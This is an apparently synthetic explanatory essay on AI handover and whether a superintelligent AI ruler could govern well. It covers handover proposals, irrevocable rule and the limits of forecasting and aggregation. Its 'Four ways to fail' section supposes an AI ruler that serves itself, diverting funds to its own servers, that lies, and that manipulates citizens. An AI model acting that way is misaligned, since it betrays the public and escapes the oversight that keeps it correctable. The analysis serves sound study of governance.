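# How a superintelligent AI ruler could fail, and whether a population's pooled intelligence would govern better

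## What it would mean for an AI to govern

Government by artificial intelligence means that an AI system makes decisions that bind a whole population. So far it has only been proposed or predicted. The idea is part of an old dispute in political philosophy over whether those who know most should rule. It became a practical question once AI companies set out to build superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task.

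In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2023) take governing to mean making, applying and enforcing the rules of a community or an institution, so clubs and schools govern too. Lazar and Pascal expect pressure to delegate governing to AI at every level, because an AI that is better than most people at all mental work will very likely govern better than they do.

A handover is a deliberate transfer of governing power from humans to AI, and "handoverism" is the view that one will or should happen. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, a hostile account, uses the word more narrowly, for the belief that humanity *should* give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Some people expect a handover without wanting one. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory who did not prefer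 rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but saw no other option once superintelligence exists and thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo has also estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community, the people who work on preventing harm from advanced AI, support handover, though this is a critic's estimate and is uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has denied that he or his company supports handover.

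### Adviser, administrator, ruler

An AI could be involved in a national budget as an adviser, an administrator or a ruler. As an adviser, it forecasts tax receipts, estimates the cost of rival plans and recommends one, but ministers and parliament make the choice and can reject its recommendation. As an administrator under human law, it works within a budget passed by parliament. It pays pensions, scores bids for road contracts and settles individual claims, and a minister or a court can reverse any of its decisions. An AI counts as a ruler only if it has the final say. It then sets taxes and spending totals itself, its budget is law, and nobody else has the authority to amend it.

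The United Arab Emirates has begun to use AI in both of the lesser roles. It launched an AI adviser to its Cabinet in September 2026 (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). It also wants AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little prompting, to take on half of all government operations, services and tasks within two years (Webindia123, 2026, *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government*). AI may not take the ruler's role, however, because a federal decree-law forbids AI systems to take over the decision-making powers of government authorities and requires human review of what the systems produce (The National, 2026, *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government*).

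A law can draw these lines clearly, but practice may not follow them. American courts faced this problem with COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult the score, with a warning about its limits, so long as the score did not determine the sentence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that this rule works because the gap in ability between the tool and the judge is modest, and the judge can still think the case through alone. A judge also has good reason to distrust COMPAS, since later research found that it predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers with minimal information.

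Suppose a finance minister had a superintelligent AI adviser whose budgets had turned out better than the ministry's for ten years running. Overruling it would look reckless, so the AI would in effect set the budget, even though the minister kept the formal power to decide.

Lazar and Pascal describe a similar drift that starts from the administrator's role. An AI carries out its tasks so well that people let it choose which tasks to pursue, and later let it set the priorities behind them. Nobody seizes power. Lazar and Pascal call human oversight of automated work a "doomed project", citing decades of research on automation, but their argument needs only the weaker claim that supervisors often fail to use the controls they have.

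### Power that people can take back

How much power an AI holds is a separate question from whether people can take that power back. A central bank's interest rate decisions are binding, but a legislature can rewrite the bank's mandate or replace its leaders. An AI could set the budget on similar terms, with its figures binding for the year and parliament voting every spring on whether to renew the arrangement. That AI would be a ruler whose power could be revoked. Its rule would become permanent if the founding law provided no way to end it, or if the way provided had stopped working.

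The second possibility is harder to guard against. Rome's Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency, with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with the military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. According to Rost, the institution worked because the dictator was only somewhat more capable than the people around him and lived among peers who could punish him for staying on.

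Rost concludes from cases like this that using a power of dismissal must not require abilities that the body holding it lacks. A parliament that cannot tell whether an AI's budget is good or bad has the right to dismiss the AI but cannot know when to use it. More broadly, Rost argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly equal mental abilities, and that the assumption has never needed stating because it has always held.

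Some philosophers would object to irrevocable rule even if it went well. Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and domination as being subject to a power that could interfere at will, even if it never does. By this definition, a permanent AI ruler would dominate people even if it had excellent intentions and governed them well.

In the extreme case, an AI ruler would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agent or body that no rival can check. An AI that ruled one country would not be a singleton as long as other states or other AIs could restrain it.

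### From Plato's guardians to Bostrom's "sovereign"

Plato made the classic case for rule by the wise in the *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC. He entrusted the city to guardians chosen for ability and educated for decades, the best of whom would become philosopher-rulers. He did not think knowledge alone would keep the guardians honest, so he barred them from owning private property to leave them little to gain from office. He also allowed them to lie to the citizens for the good of the city, and proposed a founding myth to make people content with their place in society.

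Epistocracy is the modern name for rule by those who know most. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a version of it, arguing that voters' incompetence justifies restricting who takes part in politics. Two replies to this tradition bear directly on AI. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who called such schemes "guardianship", argued that they require more knowledge and virtue than anyone can supply, and that no identifiable group has ever shown the necessary competence. The political theorist Hélène Landemore bases her reply on collective intelligence, a group's ability to reach better answers or decisions together than its members reach alone. She argues that a varied group of people reasoning together will outperform individual experts.

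Neither reply clearly applies to a superintelligence. It might have the knowledge that Dahl thought no guardian could have, and Rost observes that this would show whether Dahl objected to human limits or to guardianship itself. Landemore's argument compares people with other people, and it is an open question whether it extends to a different kind of mind. The philosopher David Estlund makes a further objection, which applies however competent the ruler is. He calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer from someone's superior knowledge that they have a right to give orders.

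Thomas Hobbes cared much less about wisdom. Writing after the English Civil War, he argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a power strong enough to stop them from fighting one another. He called the state an "artificial man" that people build for their own protection, with sovereignty as its soul. In his account, subjects create the state by a covenant with each other, not with the sovereign, so the sovereign cannot break the covenant. Nor may subjects change the form of government because they have grown tired of it. In the terms used above, Hobbes's ruler is permanent for as long as it can protect its subjects.

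*Leviathan* has obvious appeal for people who fear that AI itself will bring disorder. The essay *Lev-AI-athan* describes an AI counterpart to Hobbes's sovereign, either one well-controlled system or an agency equipped with one, that could stop anyone, including rogue AIs, from causing a global catastrophe. It notes that Hobbes called his sovereign a "mortal god" and warns that a machine in that position could make catastrophic mistakes.

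Bostrom brought the vocabulary into AI research with his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which sorts possible systems by how they take instructions. An "oracle" answers questions. A "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A "sovereign" has an open-ended mandate to act in the world on its own judgement, in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range aims. Bostrom's sovereign need not rule anyone. An AI with an ongoing mandate to cure diseases would be one even if it made no laws. An AI ruler that could spend the budget as it saw fit would be a sovereign in both Bostrom's sense and Hobbes's.

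### What exists in late 2026

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) illustrates how far AI has advanced by comparing the chatbots of 2024 with the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He sees opinion on what comes next as roughly split. Some people expect a revolution on the scale of industrialisation or the internet, in which AI still does not replace everything humans do. Others think that an AI powerful enough to destroy the world may be less than three years away. Governments are starting to give AI agents routine work, but no existing AI system governs a country.

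Albania has come closest, in name, to letting an AI govern. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a virtual assistant called Diella would become a minister. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* reports that he promised to hand it decisions on public contracts gradually, and that he had also mused about a future AI prime minister. But the president's decree on the new cabinet does not list Diella as a member and makes Rama himself responsible for the "virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. An Albanian IT specialist called Diella "just a chatbot", and a month after the announcement DW found no evidence that it had a real part in decisions.

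Diella's planned role is also smaller than its title suggests. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member* describes a design in which Diella would help draft tender documents and check bids, and a human procurement expert would review its recommendations at every stage. Diella would therefore be mainly an adviser, with some administrative duties. An undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, lists the use of AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year.

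Rama had promised tenders free of corruption. A year after the announcement, investigators were looking into the agency that built Diella over an alleged bid-rigging scheme, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation concerns the agency, not the software's behavior. But people build and maintain any AI that governs, and they may have interests of their own.

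### Four ways to fail

Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what the people it serves want or need. A well-aligned ruler could still make mistakes, and a badly aligned one could do harm in several ways that need different remedies. Suppose an AI ruler cuts spending on flood defences, and a town floods the following winter.

The ruler may have made an error, meaning that it wanted what the public wanted but decided wrongly. It might have misjudged the river. It might also have misjudged the townspeople, by forecasting the flood correctly but supposing that they would rather run the risk than pay the tax.

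A ruler is self-interested if it serves aims other than the public's. Here the ruler knew the danger and knew that the town wanted protection, but it moved the money to data centres that keep the ruler running. A self-interested ruler need not be greedy or have feelings. An AI also counts as self-interested if its training has left it chasing a growth figure at everyone's expense, or if it favours the company that built it.

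Lying is asserting what one believes to be false. If the ruler assures parliament that the defences are sound because its forecasts are wrong, it is mistaken but not lying. It is not obvious what "believes" means for a machine, but a workable test is which estimate the system acts on when its own operation is at stake. For example, a ruler is lying if it tells a town that the river is safe while moving its own servers uphill to escape a flood.

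Manipulation is changing people's beliefs or wants by means that bypass their judgement. It differs from lying, which gives their judgement false information, and it can work without any false statements. The ruler might show each household whichever true story of public waste makes it angriest, when its members are most tired, until the town itself demands the cut. Openly giving people reasons that they can check and reject is not manipulation, however persuasive those reasons are.

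These failures can occur separately or together. Plato's guardians lie with good intentions. A self-interested ruler whom nobody can remove may have no need to lie. A well-meaning ruler that has made an error may lie to cover it up, or manipulate people into wanting what it wrongly thinks is good for them.

More intelligence should reduce at least some errors, such as wrong forecasts of how a river will behave. It is much less obvious why it would change a ruler's aims, and a detailed understanding of people is as useful for deceiving them as for serving them. The claim that greater intelligence removes these failures therefore needs to be tested against each one separately.

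## The case for letting an AI govern

Supporters of handover only have to show that an AI ruler would err, lie and serve itself less than human rulers do. Much of the recent debate starts from *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The essay treats the state as a service provider whose work can be automated like any other. Nobody insists that a clerk calculate a pension by hand if software can do it correctly, and on this view higher-level decisions are also work that somebody has to do well.

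Alexander separates handover from successionism, a more extreme idea that critics often confuse with it. Parekh (2026) sets out the distinction in *AI*, a newsletter post on who wants handover. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if human interests suffer. Handoverism, in Alexander's sense, keeps human interests first and holds that well-aligned AIs in positions of control might serve them best, which he finds plausible. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism, though it has defenders. The writer Ginevra Lily Davis, whose essay "The Silicon Man" Teslo discusses, calls humanity a "bootloader", the small program that starts up a bigger one. Her view does not support the case for handover, which depends on people being better off.

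### Alexander's five proposals

The essay describes five versions of handover, from weakest to strongest: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first four are named after familiar institutions, which roughly indicate how much power the AI would have.

Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of Kemalism, the secular creed of the republic's founder, Kemal Atatürk. It overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 and returned power to civilians within a few years each time. An AI in the army's position would leave ordinary politics to people and step in only when a government threatened the constitution. It would rarely use its power, but that power would be very large, because the AI could remove any government by deciding that the constitution was in danger.

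President Claude is named after Anthropic's AI model. A president runs the executive branch, usually for a fixed term and alongside a legislature and courts. An AI president would command ministries and perhaps an army, but under the usual limits it could not write the laws, and voters could replace it.

*A Parliament of Angels* suggests a legislature of several well-meaning AIs, whose laws would also bind everyone else in government. The AIs might disagree and catch each other's mistakes, but this would be a poor safeguard if they were copies of one model and shared its faults.

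In political philosophy, a "night watchman" state is a minimal one that protects people against violence, theft and fraud and leaves everything else to them. Robert Nozick defended such a state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). An AI night watchman would leave schools and pensions alone. Despite this modest role, it comes fourth out of five because an AI that guaranteed the peace against everybody, including rival AIs, would have to be stronger than all of them. That would make it what Bostrom calls a singleton, and nobody could stop it from taking on a larger role.

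The fifth proposal is unlimited in scope. Alexander supposes that people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. He would then rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity, and he asks why people should not simply prompt it with "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo tentatively reads him as favouring this version.

The comparison with a service provider does not justify telling an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit. A company that takes over a city's bus network still runs the buses where the city wants them, whereas the AI would also choose which goals to pursue. Alexander needs a further argument for giving it that choice, and the natural one is that a fully aligned AI would understand what people want better than they could express it in an instruction. That argument depends on the AI actually being aligned, but Alexander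 requires only that people be satisfied that it is, and they could be mistaken. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever determine whether an AI is aligned.

Teslo has found it hard to get a concrete account of how handover would work. She considers *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete. *AI 2040* matters to the debate partly because the people proposing handover in it work professionally on preventing AI disasters.

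### Who holds the view

Teslo's estimate of 30 to 40 percent support in the AI safety community is less precise than it sounds. As Parekh reports it, the figure covers people outside the AI companies who hold "some version" of the view, and she thinks the share is higher among those in core roles inside them. "Some version" includes somebody who would accept a Kemalist AI but dreads the God proposal, and perhaps the reluctant laboratory worker whom Teslo quotes. Williams repeats the number as the share that "supports handover", which is a stronger claim. Teslo drew on conversations in San Francisco, where she had lived for three weeks when she published her essay. Such conversations can show that a view is common in a social circle, but not reliably what percentage of a community holds it.

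The evidence about named people has the same problem, because expecting or accepting an outcome is different from recommending it. Parekh lists Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, as expecting a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview. He lists Elon Musk as resigned, because Musk feared in 2015 that humans would become an AI's pet Labradors and had come to accept it by 2026.

In November 2026 the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, calls this framing uncharitable. He suspects that the "top AI executives" reportedly pushing back are mostly at OpenAI, a competitor, and points out that anyone who lets an AI agent write code has already surrendered some of that power. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*,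 cites a 2023 slide as Anthropic's vision of a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide had full corporate approval, and he finds Amodei's public statements consistent with his denial.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike also disavows the view. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people should keep control of AIs through monitoring and with help from aligned AIs. Mowshowitz opposes handover too, but the only alternative he knows of that is both stable and no worse is not building superintelligence at all. Someone who agrees with him but expects superintelligence to be built anyway may be counted as a supporter of handover.

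This evidence shows that the view is well represented among people close to the technology, but not how many of them would support any particular proposal of Alexander's.

### The record of human rulers

In *Rule by AI*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) asks why, if alignment were solved, AIs should only advise politicians, whose biases and self-interest get in the way of good government. It would be odd to build a trustworthy adviser and then leave the decision to a less trustworthy person. Koenfucius offers no evidence that politicians are biased or self-interested, but political scientists have collected plenty.

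*Regional Favoritism* (2014), by Roland Hodler and Paul Raschky, looked for self-dealing by political leaders, using satellite images of lights at night to measure economic activity in more than 38,000 regions of 126 countries. Regions became brighter while a leader born there was in power, and the effect was largest in countries with weak political institutions and poorly educated citizens. This supports the case for an AI ruler in that leaders do steer money towards their own people, but it also weakens the case because good institutions already prevent much of this without AI.

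Short terms also discourage leaders from preparing for disasters. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), compared American election results with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. A president seeking re-election therefore has a reason to neglect flood defences and spend generously on relief after a flood. An AI ruler that didn't face elections would not have that reason.

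Lior Sheffer and colleagues used decision problems to test serving politicians in three countries for bias (*Nonrepresentative Representatives*, 2018). The politicians were at least as prone as ordinary citizens to common reasoning errors, and more inclined to keep putting resources into a failing project because of what they had already spent on it.

These results make it likely that government could be much better than it is, but they are weaker evidence that an AI would improve it. Abolishing elections would remove the incentive to neglect flood defences, but voters could no longer punish a ruler who neglected the defences for some other reason.

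### Brennan's argument from incompetence

Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) is the most developed recent argument for letting competence decide who rules, though it is about human voters. He thinks political systems are tools, like hammers, so democracy has no value as an end in itself, and people should use another system if it reliably produces more just results.

His main argument starts from a criminal trial. Suppose a jury convicts a man without listening to the evidence, or because its members dislike people like him. Even if he is guilty, the jury has wronged him, because it forcibly took away something as serious as his liberty without deciding competently. Brennan generalises this into a "competence principle" that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions imposed on them by an incompetent body, or by a competent one acting incompetently. Elections are high-stakes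 decisions, and the losing side has to live with them. Brennan concludes that if most voters know too little to choose well, they wrong the people they govern much as the jury wronged the defendant.

This partly answers Estlund's complaint that expertise does not make anyone the boss. Brennan agrees that it does not, but he claims that incompetent people have no right to boss others around. That is a reason to take power away from them, but it doesn't settle who should get it. He therefore considers several schemes, including extra votes for the well informed and a council of people who have passed an exam. The council could strike down laws but not make any, so its power would resemble a Kemalist AI's. He also suggests trying epistocracy on a small scale first.

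Brennan's competence principle supports AI rule less than it seems to, because it sets only a minimum standard. A jury that weighs the evidence carefully keeps its authority even if a cleverer jury is available. By the same reasoning, a parliament that governs competently would not lose its right to govern because a superintelligence could do better. The case for handing over power has to rely on Brennan's other idea, that people should use whichever system works best, which is much more controversial.

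### Whether refusing would be wrong

Part of the appeal of handing government to an AI is moral. Imagine a country's health ministry has run an AI alongside its human leaders for years, and everyone accepts the finding that the AI's decisions would prevent 10,000 deaths a year. The minister declines to hand over, saying that people ought to govern themselves. A patient may refuse a better surgeon because the patient bears the risk, but the minister's refusal falls on 10,000 other people, many of whom would gladly have accepted the AI. Most people would call it unethical for a government to choose a worse vaccine out of national pride, and supporters of handover see the minister's refusal the same way.

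The argument is strong where its assumptions hold. Someone who values self-government can reply that it is worth some deaths, but then has to say how many, which is uncomfortable. The argument is weaker when extended beyond the example, which justifies giving the AI the health ministry's decisions for as long as the figures stay good, but not a permanent transfer or a transfer of decisions where nobody has run the comparison. On many political questions, such as how to weigh longer lives against lower taxes, people also disagree about what a better result would be.

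### Four premises

Together, these arguments depend on four premises: government should be judged by its results, an AI would produce better results than people do, people could verify this before handing over power, and the AI would continue to do so afterwards.

The premises are independent of one another. A philosopher who follows Pettit rejects the first regardless of any evidence that an AI performs well. The second could be true and the third false, because an AI might govern better without anyone being able to tell in advance. An AI that passed every test could still get worse in office because its maintainers altered it or the world changed. The second premise is also broader than it looks. When Koenfucius asked Anthropic's Claude what an AI would need to rule, it first listed knowledge of every relevant fact, including what people want.

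Some of Alexander's proposals depend on the premises more than others. The table assumes that each AI would have roughly the powers of the institution it is named after.

| Proposal | Results are what count | The AI does better | People can verify it first | It stays true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Enough to override an election | At protecting the constitution | For that one task | Yes, unless someone can overrule the AI |
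| President Claude | Not strictly, as voters could choose it for any reason | At running the executive | In part, since a first term is also a trial | Until the next election |
| Parliament of Angels | Yes | At making law | Yes | Yes, unless people can dissolve it |
| Night Watchman | For security | At keeping the peace | For that one task | Yes, permanently |
| God | Yes, by a standard the AI may set | At everything | Yes, completely | Yes, permanently |

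President Claude is the least demanding of the five because voters can remove the AI, even though it gives an AI far more daily work than the Kemalist or the Night Watchman. People who can dismiss a ruler do not have to be certain about it beforehand, since they can correct a misjudgment if they notice it in time and the dismissal works. Narrowing the AI's task helps with the second and third premises, because the AI has less to be good at and people have less to check, but it does not help with the fourth if the AI cannot be removed.

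## Error: how a very intelligent ruler still gets things wrong

The case for handover assumes that greater intelligence reduces error, but intelligence reduces some kinds of error much more than others. Even a ruler that wants exactly what the public wants and never lies can make mistakes when it predicts what its policies will do, measures whether they are working, chooses among them and finds out what people want.

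### Forecasting chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of the present grow into large errors about the future. Weather is the standard example. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual forecasting limit of about two weeks to a 1966 report on an early computer model of the atmosphere, in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, a ruler that halved its measurement errors would gain only five more days of useful forecasts. To gain fifty days, it would need measurements about a thousand times more accurate.

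The two-week limit on weather forecasts may be less firm than meteorologists thought. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020, adjusting the starting conditions each time until the forecast fitted the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 percent, and a smaller set of longer runs kept some skill for more than 30 days. However, the method uses the later weather to find the right starting conditions, and nobody yet knows whether a forecaster could find them before that weather happens.

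The improvement was also partly specific to GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a second model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both models' forecasts, and the two models' forecasts then improved by much more similar amounts. So part of the original gain probably came from starting conditions that compensated for GraphCast's errors, rather than from a more accurate estimate of the atmosphere.

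Chaos makes single events harder to predict than averages. A ruler deciding how high to build a flood wall needs to know how often the river will reach a given height, not the dates. It would have more trouble with decisions that depend on a single event, such as whether a border incident will lead to war, because accidents too small for anyone to observe may determine the outcome.

### People who respond to policy

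People, unlike storms, change their plans in response to forecasts and policies. The economist Robert Lucas explained what this means for government in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), and his argument is now known as the Lucas critique. Patterns in past data depend on the policies of the time, because people took those policies into account when deciding what to do. A new policy can therefore change the pattern that the government relied on to choose it.

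Lucas mainly argued that a government could not permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, even though the two had tended to move in opposite directions. Once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear.

Consumer spending, another of Lucas's examples, shows how large the error can be. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend a fixed share of the income they expect to last and largely ignore temporary ups and downs. If that share is 90 percent, and lasting differences made up only a third of the past variation in incomes, people would appear in the data to spend 30 cents of each extra dollar. A ruler that relied on this figure would expect a permanent benefit of $100 a month to raise monthly spending by $30, but the actual increase would be $90. More data of the same kind would not help, because 30 cents was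 the right figure for the past mix of lasting and temporary differences in income.

Lucas concluded that success in short-term forecasting has no bearing on how well a model predicts the effects of a new policy. This is a problem for handing power to an AI, because the obvious way to test it beforehand is to look at its record as an adviser. Ten years of accurate forecasts under existing policies would be weak evidence that it could predict the effects of policies nobody has tried.

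A superintelligence could respond as economists did, by modelling the reasons for people's behaviour instead of extrapolating from it, and probably much better than they do. But it would also have to allow for how people react to its announcements. Suppose it forecasts the percentage of commuters who will use a bridge, and commuters stay away if they expect crowds. If actual use is 80 percent minus 0.6 times the forecast, a forecast of 80 percent would bring only 32 percent of commuters to the bridge, and only a forecast of 50 percent would be accurate.

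In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that this was too pessimistic, since an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that stay accurate after people have reacted. But Perdomo also proves that such forecasts can be right on average and explain none of the differences between cases, even where other forecasts would have made events more predictable. A ruler whose forecasts change behaviour is partly choosing what happens, so it needs a view about which outcome is better.

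The ruler could try its policies on simulated people first. *LLM Economist* (2025) describes a simulation in which an AI planner sets taxes for a population of language-model agents. The agents' sensitivity to taxes changes whenever the rates do, so the planner has to keep recalculating the best rate. Long-run outcomes were more stable when the agents periodically voted on rival planners, which counts against making the planner permanent. But simulated people are imperfect stand-ins for real ones. According to *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), groups of language-model agents drift towards consensus unless someone prompts them otherwise. A ruler that tested a divisive tax on such agents could badly underestimate the opposition.

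### When a measure becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity is likely to break down when policymakers try to use it for control. Steele (1999), in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularity may be real but depends heavily on the institutions in force when people collected the data. The popular form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops tracking its purpose once people optimise it.

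An AI ruler that wants children to learn might fund schools by their test scores, which were a good guide to learning while nothing depended on them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a guide can fail, and all of them could affect this policy.

Some schools will score highly partly through luck, so the ruler will overrate the schools at the top. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. Schools that pursue very high scores can also move outside the range in which scores and learning rise together. An extra hour of mathematics improves both, but a school that drops music and history to practise past papers all day may raise its scores while its pupils learn less.

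The ruler can cause a third failure itself by ordering lessons in test technique, which will raise scores but have little to do with learning. Finally, teachers have their own aims, and those whose jobs depend on the results may discourage weak pupils from sitting the test or change pupils' answers. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such responses to a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

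Intelligence helps with part of this, because a superintelligence could read everything that every pupil writes, which would tell it far more than one annual test. But Manheim and Garrabrant note that the damage depends on how much power goes into optimising the measure, and a very capable ruler would push the measure to extreme values sooner. Schools might also use capable AIs to find loopholes. The ruler could protect itself by keeping some measures, such as employers' views of school leavers, out of the funding formula. If scores rose for five years and employers noticed no improvement, it would have a reason to distrust the scores.

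### Picking the best of a hundred policies

A ruler can also go wrong by choosing the policy that looks best, even if the ruler's estimates are unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than estimated. This is because the top option has usually come top partly because it is good and partly because the ruler has overestimated it.

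Suppose the ruler compares 100 policies. Their true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the ruler's estimation errors independently follow the same distribution. The estimates then have variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the policy with the highest estimate looks worth about 3.5. Half of the variance in the estimates comes from error, so on average half of that policy's apparent value is error too, and its true value is about 1.8.

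The general rule, for true values that average zero, is:

expected true value = estimate × (variance of true values) ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors)

A ruler that knows both variances can apply this rule and avoid disappointment. Smith and Winkler call this kind of adjustment "disciplined skepticism". If the ruler misjudges its own error, it cannot make the right correction. Suppose it thinks its errors have a variance of only 0.25. Its estimates have a variance of 2, so it attributes the other 1.75 to real differences between policies and multiplies the winning estimate by 0.875. It expects a value of 3.1 and still gets 1.8.

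The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is over-optimism and that the choice can still be good. In this example, every estimate shrinks by the same proportion, so the winner stays the same. But over-optimism can still lead to a bad decision. If the policy has drawbacks worth 2.5 on the same scale, the ruler will adopt it expecting a net gain of 1 and suffer a net loss of 0.7.

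The ruler can also choose the wrong policy if it knows more about some policies than others. Suppose a policy already in use abroad has an estimate of 2 and an error variance of 0.25, while an untried one has an estimate of 3 and an error variance of 3. After correction, the estimate falls to 1.6 for the familiar policy and 0.75 for the untried one. A ruler that does not correct its estimates will choose untried policies too often.

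Greater intelligence has two opposing effects on the optimizer's curse, which is the tendency to overestimate the value of whichever option looks best. It reduces the curse by making the ruler's estimates more accurate. But it also lets the ruler consider more options, which makes it more likely that one of them will look best only because of an error.

| Policies compared | Error variance | Winner looks worth | Winner is worth |
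|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 4.6 |

In these figures, greater accuracy and a wider search both lead to better policies, which favors the AI. But if a ruler searches a million policies with the same accuracy as before, the policy it chooses falls short of its expectations by about twice as much. If it does not know how inaccurate it is, it will also be very confident.

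### Mistakes about what people want

All of this assumes the ruler knows what counts as a good result. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers what a superintelligence should aim at if people's stated wishes are a poor guide. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not get him what he wants.

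Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone. It is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we wish we were and had developed further together. The AI works out these wishes and acts where they agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky also wants the AI to require more agreement to make something happen than to prevent it.

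Yudkowsky expects that extrapolating a person's future wishes will sometimes fail. The wishes may be unpredictable, contradict each other, or be so far from the person's present views that no explanation would make sense to them. If the wishes are too chaotic, he wants the AI to stop visibly and safely instead of guessing.

Distance is the hardest of these problems for a government. Yudkowsky would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's real wishes while Fred protested, although he thinks different precautions apply to an AI. But the people an AI governs can't tell whether it has correctly foreseen their wiser wishes or made a mistake, because in both cases it gives them orders they reject, for reasons they can't follow.

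There is also no agreed answer to check the AI against. Steingrüber and Baum (2025) point out in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, how much they matter, and whether these questions have a single correct answer. An AI's designers therefore cannot justify its aims just by showing that the aims are correct. Steingrüber and Baum compare letting experts choose the aims with letting the people affected choose them, and suspect that neither is enough on its own.

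Even a ruler that knew exactly what each person wants would not thereby know what they want as a group. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about how to use a budget surplus. One ranks flood defences first, then hospitals, then a tax cut. Another ranks hospitals first, then the tax cut, then defences. The last ranks the tax cut first, then defences, then hospitals. Two thirds of people prefer defences to hospitals, two thirds prefer hospitals to the tax cut, and two thirds prefer the tax cut to defences. Whichever option the ruler chooses, there is another that two thirds of the population would prefer.

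The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. He asked for a procedure that turns people's individual rankings into one collective ranking and meets some modest conditions:

- It works for any coherent individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle like the one above.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
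- It does not simply follow one person's preferences whatever everyone else wants.
- Its order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, "no aggregation procedure whatsoever" meets all of these conditions when there are three or more options. This applies to an AI that infers everyone's rankings from their messages as much as to officials who count ballots. The theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the rankings, so knowing people better doesn't help an AI here.

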